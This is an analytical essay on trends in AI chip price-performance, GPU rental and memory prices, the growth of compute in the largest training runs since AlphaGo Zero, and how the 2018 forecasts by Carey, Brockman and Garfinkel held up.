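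Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT report much higher growth rates than Epoch AI does. They find that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman puts the figure at 36% for Epoch AI's wider set of chips, which includes many less common ones. Epoch AI also fits separate trends to Tensor Cores and ordinary circuits, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two, arguing that they compete for the same space on the chip.

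MIT's and Epoch AI's estimates differ much less after adjusting for price. For 16-bit arithmetic per dollar, MIT's growth rate is 41% and Epoch AI's is 30%. For 32-bit arithmetic per dollar, the rates are 31% and 30%. Nvidia's datacenter chips gained speed faster than the wider field, but their prices also rose faster, which offset most of the difference.

### Huang's law

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promoted a much faster trend. The original version of "Huang's law" was a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling about every 1.1 years. At a trade show in 2024, Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

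Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the law compares only five GPUs and counts falling precision as progress. The 2024 version starts with the P100, at 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and ends with the B200, at 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The B200 figure also assumes that two of every four numbers are zero, which lets the chip skip half the work. This is true only of networks prepared to have that pattern.

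A thousandfold gain is ten doublings. Going from 16 bits to 4 provides two of them, and skipping zeros provides one. Of the remaining seven or so, roughly two and a half came between the P100 and the V100, the first GPU with Tensor Cores. That leaves a little over four doublings in the seven years from the V100 to the B200, or one every 1.7 years.

A company that runs its models on 4-bit numbers gets more answers from each chip. But extending the performance trend that includes this gain would overstate future growth, because the number of bits can't be halved many more times.

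The MIT series has a milder form of the same problem. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for earlier chips. They argue that those chips had to do 16-bit work on 32-bit circuits anyway. From 2020, their 32-bit series uses TF32, a Tensor Core format that has only 19 bits, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that chips were about five times as fast with TF32 as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the H100 about seven times as fast. Epoch AI's own 32-bit trend excludes TF32, which helps explain why it grows 28% a year and MIT's grows 51%.

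### One step or a faster trend?

A single exponential fitted through a sudden jump will be steeper than the growth on either side of it. Nvidia's GPUs seem to be a case of this. Splitting the years from 2007 to 2025 at the arrival of 16-bit circuits and Tensor Cores gives the following:

| Period | Change | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Doublings | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
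| 2007–2016 | C870 to P100, both on 32-bit numbers | 0.35 to 10.5 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 2016–2017 | P100 on 32-bit numbers to V100 on 16-bit numbers | 10.5 to 120 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 2017–2025 | V100 to B300, both on 16-bit numbers | 120 to 2,250 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 2007–2025 | Whole period | 0.35 to 2,250 | 12.7 | 1.4 |

The doubling time of 1.4 years for the whole period agrees with the MIT study's fits. But it was about 1.8 years before the new circuits and 1.9 after them. The jump in 2016 and 2017 added about 3.5 doublings, one from shorter number formats and the rest mostly from Tensor Cores, and growth then returned to roughly its earlier pace. These rates depend on which chips begin and end each period, so the small difference between 1.8 and 1.9 is not meaningful.

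The 32-bit series supports this reading, because it rose sharply only in 2020, when Tensor Cores first handled 32-bit data. Other companies' chips made a similar jump. In 2017 Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in 16-bit arithmetic. AMD introduced its own matrix circuits in 2020, and by 2025 its best GPU was 12% faster than Nvidia's. Each company gets this jump once, when it adopts matrix circuits, and its later gains have to come from other improvements.

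Still, the return to the old pace should not suggest that the later gains were routine. Nvidia found several further sources of speed after 2017, and some of them will be hard to use again:

- **More silicon.** The H100 of 2022 has a peak of 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the B200 of 2024 has one of 2,250 trillion. But the B200 joins two large chips in one package. Each of the two is only about 14% faster than an H100.
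- **More power.** The C870 had a power rating of 171 watts, and the B300 has one of 1,100.
- **Less 64-bit arithmetic.** Nvidia has been removing the 64-bit circuits that Babcock thought neural networks didn't need. The 64-bit speed of its best GPU peaked in 2022 and has fallen since, and the B300 has very few such circuits left.
- **Even shorter numbers.** The B300 is no faster than the B200 on 16-bit numbers. Its gain is in 4-bit arithmetic, at 14,000 trillion operations per second compared with 4,500 trillion for 8-bit.

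The last item makes Epoch AI's finding of a doubling every 1.7 years since 2023 harder to interpret. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so multiplying speed by bits gives the same score. On the B300, going from 8 bits to 4 roughly triples the speed, so the chip scores 1.56 times as high on 4-bit arithmetic as on 8-bit (14,000 × 4 against 4,500 × 8).

Epoch AI says the GB300, the version of this chip paired with a CPU, has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. It seems to have used the 4-bit speed, which gives a ratio of about 180, rather than the 8-bit speed, which gives about 120.

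The GB300 accounted for over half of spending on AI chips at the end of 2025, so this choice affects the whole series. With the 8-bit figure, a dollar spent on a GB300 would buy about 1.5 times as much computing as one spent on an H100, less than the 1.76 times for the older GB200. Average price-performance would have about doubled between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, instead of growing 2.5-fold. This doubling is equivalent to growth of around 30% a year, slower than MIT's long-run rate of 41%.

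The data since 2020 show neither a lasting acceleration at fixed precision nor the collapse one would expect from the chip argument. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips kept doubling about every two years for eight years after Tensor Cores arrived. The strongest evidence that these gains are running out is in the latest generation, where progress at 16 bits came almost entirely from using twice as much silicon.

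Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because many of the gains came from short-term measures such as lower precision and joining several chips.

### Servers, rent and shortages

Launch prices cover only the chip, but a buyer also needs a server, a network, a building and electricity. Like most series, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves out running costs and infrastructure. In another comparison, Epoch AI calculates a price per GPU by dividing the inflation-adjusted price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight.

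Pricing the whole system instead of the chip alone can show faster or slower progress. Suppose a $20,000 GPU needs a $10,000 share of a server, and its successor is twice as fast, costs $30,000 and needs the same share. Speed per dollar then rises 33% for the chip alone and 50% for the whole system. Leaving out electricity probably understates progress a little, since the MIT study found that speed per watt grew faster than speed per dollar.

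Rent is what most people without a data center pay, and it can move against the trend in chips. The $6.50 an hour that Google charged for a TPU board in 2018 provides a starting point. For September 2026, Jung Seung-pil (2026), writing for the Korean outlet iNews24, gives hourly prices from Ornn, a trading platform for computing:

| Accelerator | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Rent per hour | Operations per dollar |
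|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud TPU board, February 2018 | 180 | $6.50 | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100, September 2026 | 990 | $3.28 | 10.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200, September 2026 | 2,250 | $6.75 | 12.0 × 10¹⁷ |

The best of these rates is 12 times that of 2018, a doubling every 2.4 years. This is slightly slower than the two-year doubling that MIT found for purchases. The 2.4-year figure comes from comparing one company's list price with prices on an open market.

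Epoch AI finds that the GB200, a version of the B200, delivers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar of purchase price as the H100. At September's rental prices, however, the B200 delivered only 10% more 16-bit performance per dollar than the H100. Renters therefore got little of the newer chip's gain unless they could use its 4-bit arithmetic or larger memory.

Rents were rising because chips were scarce. The four-year-old H100 had rented for $2.69 an hour a month earlier, 18% less than in September. Ornn remarked that on ordinary assumptions about depreciation, its value should have been falling. Jung attributes the rise to companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips and turned to older ones. The shortage had already begun by the spring, when SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had gone up 40%, with heavy demand from Anthropic's coding products,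 users of open models and newly funded laboratories.

Cloud companies raised their list prices as well. The cloud provider Nebius increased its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% in October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised rates at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly rate rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group of chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for chips from before 2020. The mix of listings changes from month to month, so part of the rise for the newest group may come from more listings of its most expensive chips.

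Sources can also differ considerably on the rent for the same chip in the same week. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That 29% gap equals several months of normal progress in price-performance. For late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported a B200 price of $9.52 an hour. If that figure is comparable with Ornn's, it lowers the gain since 2018 from 12-fold to 8.5-fold and lengthens the doubling time from 2.4 years to 2.8.

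Large AI companies are partly protected from these swings because they own chips or rent them on long contracts. Their costs depend more on the sellers' profit margins. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much.

But Google's price is what the company pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's is what customers pay Nvidia. Without the fourfold markup that Patel and colleagues estimated for Nvidia, the GB300 would score about 9.3, well above the TPU. That markup equals two doublings, as much as four years of progress at MIT's rate. A price war could therefore look like several years of hardware progress even if chips didn't improve, and rising margins could hide real improvements.

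Memory has recently pushed costs up. The fastest accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) reported in July that industry sources thought prices could more than double the following year, because of demand for HBM in Nvidia's new Rubin chips, the higher cost of making the latest type (HBM4) and long-term contracts that tie up supply. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper's projection that the price of a 36-gigabyte stack will rise from $600 to $1,300.

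An accelerator with 288 gigabytes of memory, as much as AMD's best chip of 2025, needs eight such stacks, which would cost $10,400 instead of $4,800. If the accelerator sold for $40,000 and its maker passed on only the extra $5,600, the price would rise 14%, offsetting about four months of progress at Epoch AI's rate. If the maker applied its usual fourfold markup to the extra cost, the price would rise 56%, offsetting about 13 months of progress.

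The price of ordinary memory has risen even more. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites the market research firm Counterpoint, which found that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Shipments grew only about 4%, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold.

Buyers don't expect the memory shortage to end soon. In *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (2026), Han reports that AI and cloud companies are signing supply contracts for three to five years. But shortages in this industry have often ended in gluts, and Howell warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) that this one could lead manufacturers to build too much capacity. A glut would make accelerators cheaper to produce without any change in their design.

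## Computing used in the largest training runs since AlphaGo Zero

Cheaper chips let a developer train a larger model for the same money, but they don't determine how much the developer spends on a single run. For almost three years after AlphaGo Zero, chips kept improving while the record for training compute barely rose.

### The stall after 2017

Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and argued that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI described it. By this count, the record for compute used in a single training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Lyzhov estimated that the largest run of 2020, which produced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

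Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 1.9 times OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero (1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP). Counting the operations in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run gives a higher total, about 3,900 petaflop/s-days, which is slightly more than GPT-3 used. On either estimate, the record doubled at most once in the 31 months between the two systems, while a 3.4-month doubling time would have meant nine doublings.

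Lyzhov thought that a training run on the old trend line would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The gap was probably wider, because extending the 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero to spring 2021 gives a run about 2,800 times as large as GPT-3's.

The computing used in training runs smaller than the record grew very fast. The model in the 2017 transformer paper took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3 used about 39,000 times as much three years later, a doubling every 2.3 months. Epoch AI found that growth in the computing used to train the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest runs of any kind. AlphaGo Zero had been far ahead of them. Since DeepMind had managed a run as large as AlphaGo Zero's in 2017, slow chips can hardly explain why nobody went much further until after 2020.

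### Separate trends for ordinary and very large systems

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022 and estimated their training compute with OpenAI's two methods. To account for errors in these estimates, they multiplied each one by a random factor between one half and two, and repeated the fit on 1,000 resampled versions of the data.

| Period | Group | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
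|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 |
| Late 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 |

A "large-scale" system is one whose compute, on a logarithmic scale, is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems of about the same date. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out these systems by eye, then chose a threshold that reproduced their selection. Lower thresholds changed the large group's doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6.

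The large systems began in 2015 with AlphaGo, which used roughly 100 times as much compute as ordinary systems. OpenAI's trend may have been so steep because it started with ordinary systems and ended with very large ones.

Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that the large systems are a distinct group, but they suspect that these systems had a different kind of funding, and cite the $35 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Even the corrected figure of about $9 million was a lot for one experiment in 2017.

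They also list possible reasons why the large group grew more slowly than the ordinary one: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies never disclosed. The chip shortage was a hardware problem, but it wasn't caused by designers running out of ways to specialize chips.

### How one program can bend a trend

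AlphaGo Zero's place at the end of OpenAI's series gave it a large influence on the slope. In an ordinary regression,

slope = Σ(t − t̄)y ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is a system's date, t̄ is the average date and y is the base-2 logarithm of its compute. The further a system lies from the middle of the period, the more it can tilt the line.

A single unusually large training run can make growth appear to speed up and then slow down, even if the underlying trend never changes. If six yearly records double every six months, except that the last is 16 times the trend value, the fitted slope is 2.57 doublings a year instead of 2, for a doubling time of 4.7 months. A new series that starts with that same record and adds five more years on the original trend has a slope of 1.43 doublings a year, or one every 8.4 months.

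Across all the systems in the data of Sevilla and colleagues, training compute doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero and every 4.5 months after that, but only every 5.7 months over the whole period. The overall growth is slower because the line fitted to the first period ends at 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, while the line fitted to the second begins at 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth as much.

Leaving out AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master makes later growth in training compute look faster. Among systems that set a record after 2016, the doubling time falls from 8.5 months to 7.5, according to the table in Sevilla and colleagues (their text gives about a year instead of 8.5 months). Epoch AI uses a broader group, the systems that ranked among the ten largest when they appeared. Their compute grew 3.3-fold a year after 2018 with the two Go programs included (a doubling time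 of 7.0 months) and 4.2-fold without them (5.8 months). Over the longer period from 2010 to 2024, leaving them out changes almost nothing (5.26-fold a year against 5.30-fold), because they fall near the middle of the period.

The slowdown was still partly real. Epoch AI's tests favor a break in the trend around 2018 even when the Go programs are excluded. Epoch suggests, with low confidence, that early experiments used little of the available hardware, so researchers could scale them up quickly by using more. Runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

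### The largest known run

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 3,100 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, or 11.6 doublings. Of these, 10.7 came in the 62 months between GPT-3 and Grok 4, an average of one every 5.8 months. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), which means a doubling every 5.2 months.

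If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from October 2017, it would have doubled 32 times by December 2026, and the largest run would use about 10³³ FLOP. The table compares this with the known record and with two guesses about larger runs:

| Largest run | FLOP | Multiple of AlphaGo Zero | Months since AlphaGo Zero | Average doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its release | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3,100 | 93 | 8.0 |
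| Grok 4, if still the largest in December 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3,100 | 110 | 9.5 |
| A forum guess for 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8,100 | 110 | 8.5 |
| Fivefold yearly growth after Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 31,000 | 110 | 7.4 |
| OpenAI's old trend | 9 × 10³² | 5.5 billion | 110 | 3.4 |

The old trend predicts nearly two million times as much computing as the largest known training run used. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. At the same price per operation, a run of 10³³ FLOP, roughly what the old trend predicts, would cost about $1,000 trillion, several times the world's yearly output.

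The forum guess comes from the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* and refers to a model that was probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. The guess is speculative, but a run of that size was feasible. Lee (2025) calculated the largest data center's monthly capacity in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 20 such runs total 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that data center could have matched Grok 4's total in about five weeks. The lack of a new public record since 2025 may therefore mean only that companies no longer disclose enough to identify one.

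Estimates for individual models are also getting weaker. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, it labeled nine estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. When a developer publishes neither the size of a model and its data nor the hardware, Epoch AI often works backward from test scores:

1. It takes models with known training compute and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to scores on each test.
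2. It finds the compute that would correspond to the undisclosed model's score.
3. It takes the median across tests.

When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and 4.6 for DeepSeek-v2. Better training methods also make newer models appear to have used more compute than they did. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computing while they answer, so it doesn't cover many recent systems.

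Two estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about three. The estimate based on its test scores is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI elsewhere uses a rough figure of $200 million for the model's pretraining, which would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at Grok 4's price per operation.

Errors of this size matter less for the long-run trend. If the estimate for Grok 4 is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the average doubling time from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 is still between 7.0 and 9.3 months. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released loss curves, which Kaplan says laboratories rarely share. These curves don't settle the question, because both better methods and more compute lower loss.

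### What the record leaves out

Until around September 2024, pretraining a language model typically took about 100 times as much compute as the later stages of training, or post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that researchers then found ways to make much better use of post-training. The new methods teach a model to reason before it answers, and by Epoch AI's rough estimate they let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer who once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match that performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.

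GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI could have gained still more by applying the new methods to a larger model, but that competition left too little time for the extra experiments and training data this would have required.

The model with the largest training run is not reliably the best. The compute used in the largest run rose about 24-fold in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, yet most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, which xAI had pretrained on more data than any other model, did not seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

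Epoch AI expected the earlier growth in training compute to resume, though perhaps not for long, as developers expanded post-training. By one estimate it cites, they were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and any further growth would then raise the total substantially.

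Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say what counts as training. The model learns from the results of attempting many problems, so part of the compute goes into running it, as in AlphaGo Zero's self-play. In 2024 Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero out of its preferred trend partly because most of the system's compute went into generating games. That reason is less convincing now that leading language models also generate some of their own training data. Developers can also have a large model write training text for a smaller one, and it's unclear whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one.

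The series counts only final training runs, so it leaves out experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025. A run as expensive as Grok 4's would have cost a tenth of the 2024 amount.

Running models for users takes a further share of computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for all purposes at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. Running at a third of their peak speed, 1.7 million H100s could repeat the largest known training run in about ten days.

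A developer's total computing capacity may become a more useful measure than its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) extends estimates of this capacity to five leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a developer that quadruples its capacity every year is taking a growing share of the supply.

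### How much the chips contributed

For the largest runs since 2018, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the run. A factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 0.50 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69× | 0.76 | 41% |
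| Longer runs | 1.53× | 0.61 | 33% |

(Because of rounding, the shares add up to 101%.)

Together these factors give growth of 3.6-fold a year, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more of the factors. Utilization may also have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had figures for it. The estimated growth in chip speed depends somewhat on the starting date, and is 1.6-fold a year if the data begin in 2017.

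Breaking down the growth in compute by spending gives a similar answer. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, multiplies 2.6-fold yearly growth in spending by a 1.35-fold gain in operations per dollar to get 3.5-fold growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives slightly lower growth in spending, 2.4-fold, and bases each run's cost on how long it occupies the cluster, so longer runs count as more spending. If Redwood calculates spending the same way, dividing 2.6 by the 1.53-fold growth in run length leaves 1.7-fold growth in spending on larger clusters. On that assumption, better price-performance accounts for 24% of the growth in compute, longer runs for 34% and larger clusters for 42%.

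By either method, chips therefore account for about a quarter of the recent growth. Growth from longer training runs is the hardest to sustain, because a developer that trains for too long finishes with outdated methods and hardware. Epoch AI warns that if runs stop getting longer, compute could grow more slowly after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

The same kind of accounting can show how far chips were responsible for the slowdown after AlphaGo Zero. Suppose that DeepMind used first-generation TPUs and that xAI trained Grok 4 in 16-bit arithmetic on chips as fast as the H100. In doublings per year:

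| | AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| More chips, longer runs and utilization | 2.4 | 1.1 | −1.4 |
| Total | 3.6 | 1.5 | −2.1 |

(Because of rounding, the changes in the first two rows don't match the other columns exactly.)

On these assumptions, slower progress in chips explains about a third of the slowdown, or about a sixth if AlphaGo Zero used second-generation TPUs. Most of that progress did not come from the switch to TPUs. The first TPU's lead of 2.1 doublings over the P100 GPU averages 0.4 doublings a year over the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. If designers could never repeat any of that gain, this would explain only about a fifth of the slowdown.

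## Forecasts from spending and how they fared

Most of the recent growth in training compute came from using more chips for longer, which costs money. In 2018, when compute seemed to be doubling every 3.4 months, several people tried to estimate how long anyone could afford that growth and what a slowdown would mean for AI.

### Carey's model

Two months after OpenAI published its trend, Ryan Carey asked in his guest post for AI Impacts when the largest experiment would cost more than anyone could afford. The answer depended on how fast the cost of experiments was rising, what the largest one cost at the time, and how much the richest buyers could spend on one.

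Carey took OpenAI's trend as a doubling of compute every 3.5 months, which is a tenfold increase every 0.97 years. He used two rates for the fall in the price of an operation: tenfold every 4 years, the long-run trend, and tenfold every 12 years, the more recent one. In tenfold steps a year, the growth in cost is the growth in compute minus the fall in price: 1 ÷ 0.97 − 1 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.78 at the faster rate and 1 ÷ 0.97 − 1 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.95 at the slower one. At these rates, the cost of the largest experiment grows tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey got 1.1 to 1.4 years because in a footnote he treated 0.97 as the number of tenfold steps in a year, when it is the number of years in a step. The error makes his time limits 7% to 9% too long, which doesn't change his conclusions.

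He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million. He set a spending ceiling of $20 billion for a private project, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. For a government project, his ceiling was $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP. The Manhattan Project's three-year cost was nearly 1% of GDP in 1945, and NASA's budget peaked at about 0.5% during the Apollo program.

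| | Tenfold steps | Carey's calculation (years) | With the slip corrected (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $20 billion (private) | 3.3 | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
| $10 million to $200 billion (state) | 4.3 | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Extra time if compute becomes 1,000 times cheaper | 3.0 | 3.4–4.2 | 3.2–3.8 |

In round numbers, Carey gave a private project 3.5 to 4.5 years and a state 5 to 6.

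The last row matters most for the argument about chips. Carey imagined new hardware that made computing 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual fall in prices. Because costs were growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, this would have extended the trend by only 3 to 4 years. The switch from GPUs to TPUs gave one or two doublings, compared with ten in Carey's scenario, so in this model it would have extended the trend by four to ten months.

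The starting cost makes little difference either. If training AlphaGo Zero cost DeepMind closer to $1 million, as the wear on its hardware suggests, the private limit comes one step later, at between 4.9 and 6.0 years. Carey called his limits upper bounds because the trend could end sooner if AI research proved less economically useful than people expected.

### Brockman's forecast and Garfinkel's doubts

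Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief technology officer at the time, had given Congress a bolder forecast in June 2018. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he expected the trend to continue for five more years "using only today's proven hardware technologies". He compared the growth so far to a phone battery that used to last a day and now lasted 800 years. After five more years, he said, it would last 100 million years. An increase from 800 to 100 million years is 125,000-fold, or about 17 doublings in 60 months, so he meant the same 3.5-month doubling time.

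His written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, was more careful about the numbers. It said current methods allowed "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years. OpenAI was tracking over 45 hardware startups, most of which used proven technology, and researchers were learning to use more chips at once.

Carey answered in a footnote that the obstacle was money. In his model, five more years of the trend would raise the cost of the largest experiment to between $39 billion and $268 billion. No company could pay that, and a government could sustain the trend for at most another year.

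Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who also wrote a guest post for AI Impacts, questioned what the trend implied about progress. OpenAI had presented fast growth in compute as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, in two steps:

1. People could already see how much AI had improved. If compute had grown faster than they thought, each doubling must have achieved less than they thought.
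2. Faster growth in compute is also harder to sustain, so the slowdown would come sooner.

Figures from Brockman's testimony show how strong the effect could be. At the rate of Moore's law, compute would have grown 12-fold over the six years, or 3.6 doublings. Someone who had assumed that rate and then learned that compute had doubled 18 times should conclude that each doubling produced only a fifth as much progress as they had thought. If compute growth then fell back to Moore's law and nothing else changed, progress would slow to a fifth of its earlier pace.

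Garfinkel thought this should be the default interpretation, because people usually treat rapidly rising research inputs as bad news. The pharmaceutical industry, for example, worries that drug discovery has stayed steady while its research spending has grown exponentially.

He also considered the reply that past returns might matter little if AI is approaching a threshold, such as the computing power of the human brain. To make this case, a forecaster would have to estimate the threshold from independent evidence, show that AI would reach it before growth in compute stopped, and argue that this much compute would be nearly sufficient for systems that can do much of what people do. OpenAI's data would then mean that the threshold was closer, perhaps five years away instead of ten.

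Garfinkel answered that it is very hard to make all three parts convincing. He thought that even if someone did, the data would mainly change estimates of when such systems would arrive in the scenarios where they arrive soon, and wouldn't make those scenarios much more likely.

Carey had tried the first two parts. The estimates he used for simulating a brain ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, with a median of 10¹⁸. Running the median simulation for 18 years, the length of a human childhood, takes about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He expected the largest experiment to pass that level within 3.5 years if the trend held. A system that learned more slowly than a person would need more compute. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman after about 2.5 million games, which would take a person about 285 years at one game an hour. A 285-year simulation would take about 16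 times as much compute as the 18-year one, a level the largest experiment would reach 14 months later if the trend held.

### How the 2018 forecasts fared

The 3.4-month trend ended well before cost could have stopped it. In Carey's model, the largest experiment would have cost between $0.7 billion and $1.9 billion by the time GPT-3 appeared in 2020. GPT-3 itself cost about $4.6 million to train, according to an estimate cited in *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a Georgetown University study. Many companies could have spent a hundred times as much, but none did. Carey's ceilings were correct as upper bounds, but they do little to explain why the trend failed.

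His assumption about prices has held up. He assumed they would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, which means price-performance would double every 1.2 to 3.6 years, and the recent estimates of 1.7 and 2.0 years are within that range. But he overestimated what a given amount of computing would cost. At his earliest private limit, the largest run would have used about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for $20 billion. At Grok 4's price per operation, it would cost about $1.1 billion. His estimate was too high because he started from a high figure for AlphaGo Zero and because growth was slower than the trend implied, which gave prices more time to fall.

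Brockman's spoken forecast was too high by a factor of about 1,000. Another 125,000-fold increase on AlphaGo Zero would have meant a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2023, but GPT-4, released that March, took 2.1 × 10²⁵. Chip supply was an obstacle as well as money. At a third of their peak speed, about two million H100s would have needed a year to do the calculation, and according to Epoch AI, TSMC, which manufactures the chips, made only one to two million of them in 2024. The written forecast did better, since GPT-4 still used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

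Garfinkel was right that growth would slow, since the compute record has taken more than twice as long to double since AlphaGo Zero as it did before. But he was wrong to expect that progress would disappoint. GPT-3 used about twice as much compute as OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero had learned one board game, while GPT-3 could write simple computer programs and news articles that people took for human work. The returns on a record-breaking run thus depended heavily on what the developer chose to train, and better software raised them further.

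He had partly anticipated this problem. He noted at the end of his post that OpenAI's data cover only the best-funded projects, and would imply little about future progress if the compute available to a typical talented researcher matters more.

The second part of the threshold argument has more or less come true, about three years later than Carey projected and without the 3.4-month trend. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, nearly nine tenths of his median estimate for a simulated childhood. This is little evidence about the third part, because the brain estimates differ by a factor of more than 300 billion. AlphaGo Zero had already passed the lowest estimate, which implies only 200 petaflop/s-days for a childhood, yet it could only play Go. This supports Garfinkel's doubt that having enough compute is nearly sufficient.

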